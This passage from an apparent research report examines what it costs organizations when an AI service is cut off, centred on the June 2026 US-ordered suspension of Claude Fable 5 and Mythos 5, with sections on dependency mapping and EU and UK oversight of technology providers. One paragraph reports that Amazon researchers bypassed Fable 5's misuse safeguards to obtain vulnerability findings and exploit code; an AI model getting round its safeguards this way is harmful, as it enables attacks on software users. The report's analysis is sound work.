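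A notice can also reach someone who cannot act on it. Kim found developers who first learned of a retirement from an error message, and points out that providers email whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. In *Deprecation Notice*, a customer of the business software company Zoho posted OpenAI's email about the Assistants API, which Zoho's product used. The customer had a year's warning, but only Zoho could change the code, so all they could do was ask on Zoho's forum how the change would affect them.

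## Services cut off by order: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models and other cases

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide to comply with a US government order, giving users little more than an hour's notice. It had released the model three days earlier as the most capable one it sold to the general public. By comparison, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o for the second time. According to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. The episode is of limited use for estimating what a suspension costs, because few organizations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

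### The order and how long it lasted

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. White House technology adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

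The order that followed barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The department did not make the order public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a license for certain exports. The department had often used this power over chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Customers could not read the order, so they could not know what would end the suspension.

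| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that it is revoking access |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API begins rejecting requests for Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
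| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own services |

The times on June 12 come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), IsDown's copies of the two status notices (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026; *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026), and Willison (2026). Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute until it stopped answering.

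News reports differ on the length of the suspension, from two weeks to three. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported at 12:20 p.m. on July 1 that Fable 5 was already back. For people who used Anthropic's own services, the interruption therefore lasted between 18 days and 18 days 14 hours, which is shorter than Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. It covered 12 full weekdays, so H, the number of hours lost, was about 96 for a firm that works eight hours a day.

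Other customers waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service would follow "as quickly as possible". GitHub Copilot had the model again on July 1, according to a GitHub post copied by traeai (2026).

More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were allowed to use Mythos 5 again from June 26, after two weeks without it. But when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access, But Not for Everyone* (Willing, 2026) therefore called the return partial.

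Fable 5 also came back with restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so developers who kept triggering the filter still could not fully use Fable 5 after July 1. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance at first, and would later have to pay for it separately. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that standard enterprise plans included no Fable 5 allowance, so companies could not use the model unless they had turned on extra payments.

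### How the cut-off reached customers

Willison's last request returned a 404 ("not found") error and an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Many programs wait and retry when a service is overloaded, which would have been useless here. A program that automatically tried a second model would have kept working, though its answers might have been worse. In Anthropic's own apps, sessions already running on Fable 5 ended, and new ones started on another model such as Opus 4.8.

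Buying Fable 5 through one or more resellers did not protect customers from the suspension, because every seller depended on Anthropic's permission. AWS revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked.

The cut-off came late on Friday evening in the US and early on Saturday in Europe, so most offices had the weekend to change the model name in their programs and check that the old model still met their needs.

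The suspension barely shows in outage records. IsDown's copies of both status notices carry the label "minor". Anthropic reported API uptime of 99.46% for the 90 days to late August, a period that includes the entire suspension. Counting the 18-day withdrawal of one model as full downtime would have put uptime at about 80%, which would have badly exaggerated the disruption because the other models kept running. But the 99.46% figure leaves the withdrawal out altogether. A researcher who took H from uptime figures would miss suspensions of single models.

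The main fallback also had trouble. IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on June 16 about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and that Opus 4.8 had errors at that rate for over an hour more. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of errors that night. The errors may have been unrelated to users switching from Fable 5, since they began four days after the suspension and Anthropic's models often have such incidents. But customers who switched to another model from the same provider were still exposed to its ordinary outages.

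### What customers are known to have lost

No reliable total exists for what the suspension cost users of the two models. The public evidence consists of a few statements about who lost access, some usage data and several readings of Anthropic's revenue.

According to SiliconANGLE, Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. This is the most serious harm anyone has alleged. Tugendhat did not name the hospitals in the reported remarks, and it seems unlikely that a hospital had made a three-day-old model essential to its research, though some may have just begun a project with it. Outsiders can't check the claim, though Anthropic or its resellers presumably could by looking at their customer lists.

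Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to people who upgraded their subscriptions between June 9 and June 14. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), they had to cancel by June 20, eleven days before the model came back.

The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models from different providers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used OpenRouter's traffic figures to argue that the suspension had driven customers to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

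| Week in 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Share of GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 to 8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| June 9 to 15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| June 16 to 22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| June 23 to 29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the week of the launch and the end of the month. But GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, was much cheaper and would have attracted customers anyway. The zeros in the last column seem to be wrong. The same post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, close to 2% of the total, so GLM's real gain was smaller than the one in the table.

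Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by only 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was still about a fifth more than in the week before the launch. The most likely explanation is that most users went back to the Claude models they had been using the previous week. OpenRouter's customers can probably switch models more easily than most, because the service is designed for switching. The traffic figures also don't measure whether the work suffered, since a request that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still counts as Anthropic's.

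Anthropic's revenue shows a similar pattern. The Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reported that revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's action, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison quoted. The investor newsletter Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* correctly objects that two readings so far apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Even a precise figure would measure only Anthropic's loss, not the cost to others.

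Few businesses seem to have needed the model, judging by spending after its return. Willison also quotes data from the payments company Ramp, which tracks the bills of about 70,000 companies. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable 5 came third, so its share was at most 8.3%. A large part of the reason was probably its price, which was twice that of the Opus models. The new limits on its use may also have reduced spending.

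### Waiting without an end date

Customers had little to go on when deciding whether to wait for Fable 5 or adapt their products to another model, as FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) shows. On June 18, the forecasting company's median estimate for the model's return was July 22, with an 80% chance of a return between late June and the end of January 2027. Five days later the company moved the median to July 9, and the model came back on July 1.

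Suppose a software firm loses $1,000 a day because it is using an older model that its product hasn't been adapted to. Adapting the product would cost $25,000 and take effect at once. The table shows how much the firm would lose by waiting from June 18.

| Date of return | Loss from waiting | Gain from adapting at once |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 (actual) | $13,000 | −$12,000 |
| July 22 (median forecast) | $34,000 | $9,000 |
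| January 31, 2027 (end of the range) | $227,000 | $202,000 |

Adapting at once would have been sensible, but would have turned out to waste $12,000. Firms that did so lost money that a count of lost hours would not include. An order that stated a review date or the conditions for lifting it would have reduced this loss, even if the model returned no sooner.

After the suspension, FutureSearch left its estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, because the order had not affected the models that earned most of the money. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by that month from about 88% to 78%, but Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, slightly earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

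### Why a later suspension could cost far more

Almost every Fable 5 customer in June 2026 had been using another model a week earlier. They still had their old prompts, and their old model was still running. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that the direct damage was limited because businesses had not had time to build Fable 5 into their systems.

A year after a release, customers have fitted their products to the new model and may have stopped maintaining the old version. The provider may also have retired the model they used before. The table shows how much this matters by applying the cost formula to an invented firm with value added of $10,000 an hour. The firm is without the model for 96 working hours, makes up none of the work later and pays no switching cost.

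| Situation | Work that needs the model (D) | Share the fallback covers (F) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days after release | 2% | 95% | $960 |
| One year after release, with other models still running | 40% | 70% | $115,200 |
| One year after release, with all the provider's models off and rivals overloaded | 40% | 15% | $326,400 |

The second loss is 120 times the first, although the suspension lasts just as long. The percentages are guesses, but only implausible ones would make the three-day case a good guide to the others.

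The situation in the last row could happen. When Anthropic tested the Amazon findings, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Even the small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic cited this as evidence that the order was unjustified. But a government that took the danger seriously and wanted to be consistent could have suspended all those models, including the ones customers were using as fallbacks. An insurer or hospital that plans to fall back on a rival provider's model assumes that the reason for a suspension will apply to only one provider.

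Customers may be better prepared for the next suspension. A company founder quoted by McCann advised firms to "plan a second model into the contract", and OpenRouter introduced a product that combines several models to approach Fable 5's performance. But Kim's study of retired models found that software designed to make switching easy barely reduced the share of customers who moved late. The June suspension also began on a Friday night, and the next one could begin during working hours.

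### The federal order to stop using Anthropic's products

US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude through the software company Palantir from late 2024. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

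In early March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". This required the military to stop using Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in their government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A contractor could keep Claude for its commercial customers, but might then have to maintain two versions of the same product. It would also have to check whether any software it bought from others ran on Claude.

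The president allowed the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position a six-month phase-out but required other agencies to stop at once. Six months is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long replacement would take. It was probably as much a political compromise as a technical judgment, so it may be too short for a classified system whose replacement needs new security approval, and far longer than an office needs to change its chatbot.

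On June 26, four months after the order to stop using Anthropic's products, the government allowed a group of organizations that included federal agencies to have Mythos 5. Apparently the agencies hadn't finished replacing Anthropic's products, or some still wanted what only Anthropic sold. Other models may have been adequate for drafting memos but not for finding flaws in critical software. F can therefore be close to 100% for most of an agency's work but close to zero for the part it cares about most.

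In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The two rulings could have left a contractor that had spent the summer replacing Claude unsure whether it had wasted its money.

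Anthropic warned in the prospectus it published before selling shares that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the order and the designation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, gives no dollar figure. Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic would bear these losses, but taxpayers bear the agencies' costs, such as staff time, new approvals and running two systems side by side. An agency has little reason to add up those costs in public while the government is defending the order in court.

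### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, had come to depend on Microsoft's services over years. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off its services to the company, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Indian law did not require the cutoff, and Nayara had paid for its licenses. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services on July 30, about eight days after cutting them off.

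Nayara's case did not involve an AI service, but it shows what the Fable 5 suspension could not, which is the effect of a cutoff when the supplier also holds the customer's records. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data. It turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, which could carry new messages but could not supply the old ones. A firm that loses API access to a model still has its prompts and documents, so it can send them to another provider. A firm whose AI assistant runs inside the same company's email and file storage might lose the assistant, its files and its means of instructing staff all at once.

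Service can return quickly when the supplier suspended it because of a legal judgment that the supplier can revise. Nayara's lawsuit gave Microsoft a reason to reconsider within days. Anthropic's customers had no comparable option in June 2026, because suing Anthropic would not have removed the government's order.

Nayara's losses are no easier to measure. The sanctions also disrupted its shipping and payments, and it cut back refining that month because it was struggling to move its fuel. A researcher who simply compared its output before and after July 22 would wrongly attribute much of that damage to Microsoft. To isolate the effect of Microsoft's cutoff, the researcher would need to know which work was delayed or stopped because staff had no email, such as sending invoices, and which would have stopped anyway because no tanker would take the cargo.

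| | Fable 5, 2026 | Federal order, 2026 | Nayara, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | about an hour | up to six months for defense agencies, none for others | none known |
| Scope | all users worldwide | federal agencies, and contractors' defense work | one company |
| Time to build dependence | three days | more than a year for some agencies | years |
| Fallback | older Claude models and rivals | rivals, some needing security approval | another email provider |
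| Length | about 18.5 days | designation still in force and in dispute in October 2026 | about 8 days |
| Documented loss | no reliable total | no dollar figure in the reports on the prospectus | not separable from the sanctions |

The Nayara interruption was the shortest of the three and affected the fewest people, but it may well have harmed the average affected user the most. If so, multiplying users by hours lost would rank these cases in the wrong order.

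## Mapping which organizations depend on an AI service

Multiplying users by hours is a poor way to rank interruptions because it leaves out what the users were doing. A dependency map can supply that information by recording which organizations rely on which services, directly or through other firms. A good map describes each link in enough detail to estimate the harm if it broke.

### What to record about each link

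A useful record lists the service and the model version, since an interruption may affect only one version. The June 2026 suspension stopped Fable 5 but left Anthropic's older models running. The record also includes the task, because a hospital may use the same model for discharge papers and for its newsletter. Hospital staff then have to judge how critical each task is and how long it can wait before harm begins. The last two entries are the fallback and whatever the fallback depends on.

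The table maps the clinic from the earlier example, with some invented details. The clinic considers its records system critical and the draft notes only important.

| Dependent | Needs | Task | Harm begins after | Fallback | Fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | software firm's program | drafting notes | 2 hours | doctors type the notes | records system |
| Software firm | Model 1 | writing the drafts | seconds | Model 2 | host X |
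| Model 1's provider | host X | running the model | seconds | none | |
| Clinic | records system | reading and storing notes | minutes | paper | nothing |
| Records system's supplier | host X | running the system | seconds | none | |

The clinic is less protected than the first two rows suggest, because host X appears in three of the five rows. The software firm has a second model and the doctors can type, but if host X fails, Model 1 stops, Model 2 can't replace it, and the doctors have no working records system to type into.

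Suppose Model 2 can write 90% of the notes. If Model 1 alone fails for eight hours, the clinic loses about $200 of doctors' time, a tenth of the $2,000 it would lose without a second model. If host X fails, the clinic loses the whole $2,000, plus the time it takes to copy paper notes into the system. Nobody in the chain could predict this from their own records, because the clinic knows only the first and fourth rows and each of its suppliers knows only its own row.

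Maps also go out of date, because firms change suppliers and AI models often last a year or less. A map therefore needs a date for each link and for the last test of its fallback.

### What a provider can learn from its own records

A provider's billing records list each customer's name, spending and model versions, and its traffic logs show when each request arrived. The logs can also give clues to the cost of an interruption. A customer that sends requests throughout the working day probably has people waiting for answers, while one that sends a large batch at 2 a.m. may be able to wait until the next night. If a customer's traffic rises above normal after an outage, it is probably working through a backlog, which gives a rough value for M, the share of lost work that it makes up later. The logs are much less useful for estimating F, the share that a fallback covers, because a customer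 sends the provider no requests whether it has switched to a rival or stopped work.

Many of an AI provider's customers are firms that resell the model. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts. One belongs to a cloud host that resells the model to 5,000 companies, and 50 belong to software firms with 200 customers each. If none of these groups overlap, 16,000 organizations depend on the provider, and it bills one in sixteen of them. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs let customers attach an anonymous code for each end user. These codes could help a provider count end users, but they wouldn't show whether a user is a doctor or a hobbyist.

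A provider could ask its resellers who their customers are, but the resellers have a good reason to refuse, because the provider also sells directly and could use the list to win those customers over. A regulator or another outsider that both sides trusted might get the information more easily.

### Public sources and outside measurement

Some of the missing links are public. European data protection law requires a firm that handles personal data for a client to get the client's permission before passing the data to another company. Many software firms therefore publish a list of these companies, called subprocessors, with the purpose and country of each. A clinic could check its supplier's list for AI providers it may not know it depends on.

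These lists exist to protect privacy, so they omit most of what a cost estimate needs, such as the model version, the volume of requests and the fallback. They may also include a provider that the firm uses only for an optional feature. A firm that buys Claude through AWS may list only AWS, leaving out Anthropic, which could withdraw the model.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Security teams use it to find out which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials adds models and training data, and both of the main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for them. If a developer completes those fields carefully, a bill of materials can supply the exact model version that a subprocessor list leaves out. But a program that calls a model over the internet doesn't contain the model, so an automatic scan of the code may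 find only the provider's client library. The model's name may be in a settings file that the firm can change without releasing new software. A bill of materials also doesn't list the product's buyers, so identifying the organizations that depend on a model requires the seller's customer list too.

Researchers can also look for dependencies from outside. A browser shows which other companies a web page contacts, and a company's public DNS records may contain a code proving to an AI provider that the company owns its domain. These traces show that a relationship exists, but as Laux and colleagues warned insurers, they can't easily show what the company uses the AI for. The most important traffic often can't be seen from outside. When the clinic's program sends a transcript to a model, the request goes from the software firm's servers to the provider's, so the clinic's browser never contacts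 the provider.

Outages can expose some of these hidden links. On September 3, 2026, Cursor reported errors that it attributed to Anthropic. Even without such a statement, a product that repeatedly fails within minutes of one provider's outages, but not during rival providers' outages, probably depends on that provider. This method overrepresents badly prepared firms, because a product with a working fallback would show no errors. It can also produce false matches, because two companies that share a cloud host may fail together even if neither depends on the other.

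Company filings are less helpful for mapping dependence on AI than they were for Barrot and Sauvagnat's study of US natural disasters. The disclosure rule used in that study covers only a listed company's very large customers. An AI provider with many thousands of customers may have few that large, and those are likely to be cloud hosts or big software firms. The rule leaves out a clinic, however badly it needs the service. Companies sometimes mention in the risk section of an annual report that they depend on a supplier, but usually without saying what would happen if they lost it. Value-added-tax records like Hungary's cover far more firms but don't show how the buyer used what it bought.

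### Research maps of AI supply chains

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) was an early public attempt to map AI dependencies. By March 16, 2023, the map included 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organizations, joined by 356 dependencies, such as Bing's reliance on GPT-4. The paper proposed that a community maintain the map. But 70 applications were a tiny part of the market even then, and the map covered products and datasets but not the businesses that used them.

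Many technical dependencies also don't matter in an interruption. A model keeps working if its training dataset disappears, but an application that calls the model stops when the model stops. To estimate the cost of an outage, a researcher would need to include the dependencies required to run a service and exclude those required only to build it. When a model is retired, the old dataset may matter again, because a firm that has to train a replacement may need it.

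*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants behind AI products into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and users themselves. Intermediaries do jobs such as adapting a model or monitoring its answers, and the failure of any one of them could stop the product. In many cases, though, the big cloud companies also supply these services, so a firm that believes it has three suppliers may depend on a single company.

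Hopkins and colleagues found that AI supply chains often come with little documentation of who depends on whom, and that they lack the backups and clear divisions between parts that make failures easy to isolate in other supply chains. Someone mapping these dependencies can use their categories to decide which kinds of company to ask about. The categories don't measure how many companies of each kind there are or how much each would lose, and no public research map appears to do so.

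### The EU's registers of technology contracts

Financial supervisors in the European Union have gone further in mapping dependence on technology providers than anyone in AI. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, many kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding sites, must keep a register of their technology contracts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out what goes in the register. Many of the register's fields correspond to parts of the cost formula, though several apply only to services that support a critical or important function.

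| What the firm records | Form of the answer | Use in a cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the function is critical or important | yes, no or not assessed | which links to study first |
| Target time for restoring the function | hours | how soon harm begins |
| Reliance on the service | four levels | D |
| How hard the supplier is to replace | four levels | F |
| Whether an alternative supplier exists | yes, no or not assessed | F |
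| Whether there is an exit plan | yes or no | S |
| Notice needed to end the contract | days | time to prepare for a retirement |
| Yearly cost of the contract | money | the supplier's lost revenue |
| Position of each supplier in the chain | 1, 2, 3 and so on | indirect links |

The definitions of the levels of reliance take time into account. Under "material reliance", a disruption lasting more than a few minutes or hours does significant harm but remains manageable. Under "full reliance", the function stops immediately and for a long period. These definitions are much more useful than a yes-or-no question about whether losing a vendor would cause disruption.

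The last field in the table makes a map possible. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection program from a software firm, which uses an AI provider's model, which runs on a cloud host. The software firm gets rank 1, the AI provider rank 2 and the host rank 3, and each entry with a rank of 2 or more also identifies the company that receives the service. Because every company has a standard identification code, a supervisor can combine the registers of hundreds of banks and find the host at the end of all their chains, even if no bank buys from it directly.

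Firms generally have to record a subcontractor only if it supports a critical or important function and its failure would impair the service. If the same model only drafts the bank's marketing emails, the bank can leave the AI provider off the register. This rule keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out links that seem minor to each bank and might add up to a substantial loss across thousands of banks.

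None of the register's 19 types of service is specific to AI, so a bank would probably file a model under a general heading such as cloud services or data analysis. The templates have no field for the model version, so a supervisor could find every bank that depends on Anthropic for a critical function and still not know which of them used Fable 5. Firms don't have to name an alternative supplier or say what that supplier depends on.

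The fields also can't be converted directly into money, because firms rate the impact of losing a service as low, medium or high, and each firm defines those words itself. Targets for restoring a function are given in hours, but a firm that has set no target enters 0, while one that aims to restore the function within an hour enters 1. Averaging the column with those zeros included would make the functions with no target look the most urgent.

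### From registers to critical providers

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), firms subject to DORA reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. That implies DORA covers about 18,800 firms, give or take 500 because the rate is rounded.

Three EU authorities, which supervise banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers the whole sector depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the registers, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that met the criteria could object before the final decision.

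On November 18, 2025, the authorities designated 19 critical providers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into large cloud hosts, data center companies, network and infrastructure companies, and suppliers of specialized financial technology. A lead overseer can demand information from a designated provider, inspect it and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. Financial firms remain responsible for their own contracts and fallbacks.

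The list still had 19 names in December 2026, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on December 2, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but nobody gave a timetable.

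The regime partly covers AI models, because the authorities already oversee Google Cloud and AWS, which both sell access to them. But overseeing a host doesn't give the authorities power over a developer's decision to withdraw a model, so Fable 5 would have become unavailable in June 2026 however resilient AWS was.

The quality of the registers is a more basic worry. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, and the authorities said the quality was about what they had expected. The trial took place before the law applied, so later registers may well be better. But a check can find a missing identification code far more easily than a missing supplier. A bank that has never heard of the AI provider behind its fraud-detection program can submit a register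 that passes every check and leaves the provider out.

The European Central Bank wrote in November 2026 that mapping technology supply chains could reveal common exposures and single points of failure, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The registers had existed for almost two years by then, so the ECB's wording suggests that the authorities have much of the data for such a map but haven't finished it.

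The EU also collects reports on failures, which could eventually help to estimate what it costs a firm when a service it depends on fails. Suppliers and other third parties caused nearly a third of the major incidents in 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). DORA requires the authorities' yearly summary to cover the costs of incidents. If the authorities matched each incident to the reporting firm's register, they could compare what the firm had said about its reliance and its alternatives with what it lost. Pillsbury also found that reporting practices differ between EU countries, so the first comparisons would probably be rough.

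Access to the registers is limited. The Commission's regulation describes three main uses for them: managing risk inside the firm, supervision by national authorities, and choosing and overseeing critical providers. The public can see the resulting list of providers but not the dependencies recorded in the registers. An AI provider therefore can't consult the registers to find its indirect dependents, and a clinic can't use them because DORA covers only finance.

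### The UK's critical third parties

The British regime grew out of concern about financial firms' dependence on cloud hosts. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring that dependence in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that it could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). A 2023 law then let the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party, generally on the recommendation of the Bank and two other financial regulators.

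The Treasury first used this power in July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names companies belonging to Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle. None of the four is a specialist AI developer, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended earlier that year that the Treasury designate AI as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The law doesn't limit how many suppliers the Treasury can add.

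Like the EU, Britain oversees only the services a supplier provides to the financial sector, and it leaves financial firms responsible for their own arrangements. Critical third parties must also keep regulators and the firms that rely on them informed during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Such a duty might have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026, though Anthropic couldn't have passed on anything the government hadn't told it.

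The EU began with thousands of firms' contracts and arrived at a list of 19 suppliers. The UK Treasury says it arrived at its list of four after gathering evidence and talking to suppliers. The EU's method seems better for AI, because nobody yet knows which indirect links matter most, and a regulator that starts from the best-known suppliers could overlook a small intermediary that hundreds of banks depend on.

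### Mapping one provider's dependents

No equivalent of the EU registers exists for clinics, schools or most other users of AI. A provider, or a regulator with access to its records, could still build a reasonable map by combining the sources above.

1. Define the interruption. The map needs a model version, a length and an amount of notice, and an assumption about whether rival models are available. The same link can cost nothing in one scenario and a great deal in another.
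2. Sort the provider's accounts into organizations that use the model themselves, software firms that build on it, and hosts that resell it. Subprocessor lists and bills of materials can help to identify the software firms.
3. Choose which accounts to study. Spending is a poor guide to loss, so the sample should include every account that serves hospitals, banks, utilities or emergency services, however small. It should also include the biggest accounts and a random sample of the rest.
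4. Ask each chosen customer about the task, the time until harm begins, the fallback and when somebody last tested it. Ask software firms and hosts how many customers of each type they have. They can give numbers without names.
5. Follow the chain. Put the same questions to a sample of the software firms' customers, and stop when a further step would add little to the total.
6. Trace every fallback to its provider, host, network service and login system, then look for names that appear more than once.
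7. Put a low and a high value on each part of the cost formula, and calculate a range for each link.
8. Add up the losses of value added, and check the result against the next real outage.

The table shows the seventh step for an invented provider and an eight-hour interruption with no switching costs. The software firm serves 200 clinics like the one in the example. The bank buys the model through a cloud host, so the provider would learn of the bank's use only by asking the host.

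| Dependent | Value added per hour | D | F | M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm's own staff | $2,000 | 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 0% to 50% | $400 to $7,200 |
| 200 clinics | $240,000 | 4% to 21% | 50% to 90% | 0% | $7,700 to $202,000 |
| Bank's call center | $30,000 | 10% to 20% | 50% to 80% | 0% to 50% | $2,400 to $24,000 |
| Total | | | | | $10,500 to $233,000 |

The first row covers work the firm's staff can't do without the model. It excludes subscription income because the clinics have paid in advance and their row already includes the loss.

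The high figure is 22 times the low one, and most of that uncertainty comes from the clinics. The clinics' figure depends on whether the program saves a doctor one minute a note or five, and on how many notes the second model can handle. A few days of timing doctors and testing that model would narrow the range far more than another month of research on the bank.

The sixth step can change the answer even more. If every fallback in the table runs on the same host as the original model, and that host is what failed, F is zero in all three rows and the total becomes $93,000 to $466,000. The low figure rises almost ninefold while the high figure only doubles, because the low estimate relied more on the fallbacks working. A shared host also means that the rows aren't independent, so their errors can't be expected to cancel out.

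## Whether disclosing dependency maps makes shutdown decisions more credible

A dependency map that estimates the cost of an interruption also estimates the cost of switching off a dangerous model. That estimate could prompt customers to prepare, or give the provider a reason to leave the model running.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) worried that companies would become less willing to pull their models as other firms built them into more products. In two early cases they mentioned, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta removed Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models gained more users and more sensitive uses, because customers, shareholders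 and possibly regulators would object to restrictions. They left open which users would suffer most if a company pulled a model, a question a dependency map would help to answer.

A shutdown is credible if others have reason to believe the provider will carry it out when the danger is serious. Credibility matters well before any danger appears, because customers who don't expect a shutdown have little reason to prepare for one.

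### What companies have paused since 2023

Users' protests brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in August 2025, but OpenAI had removed it to make way for a newer model. A company that reverses a product change under pressure might still keep a model offline if it posed a serious danger. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, when the model had been available for only three days, the same as Galactica.

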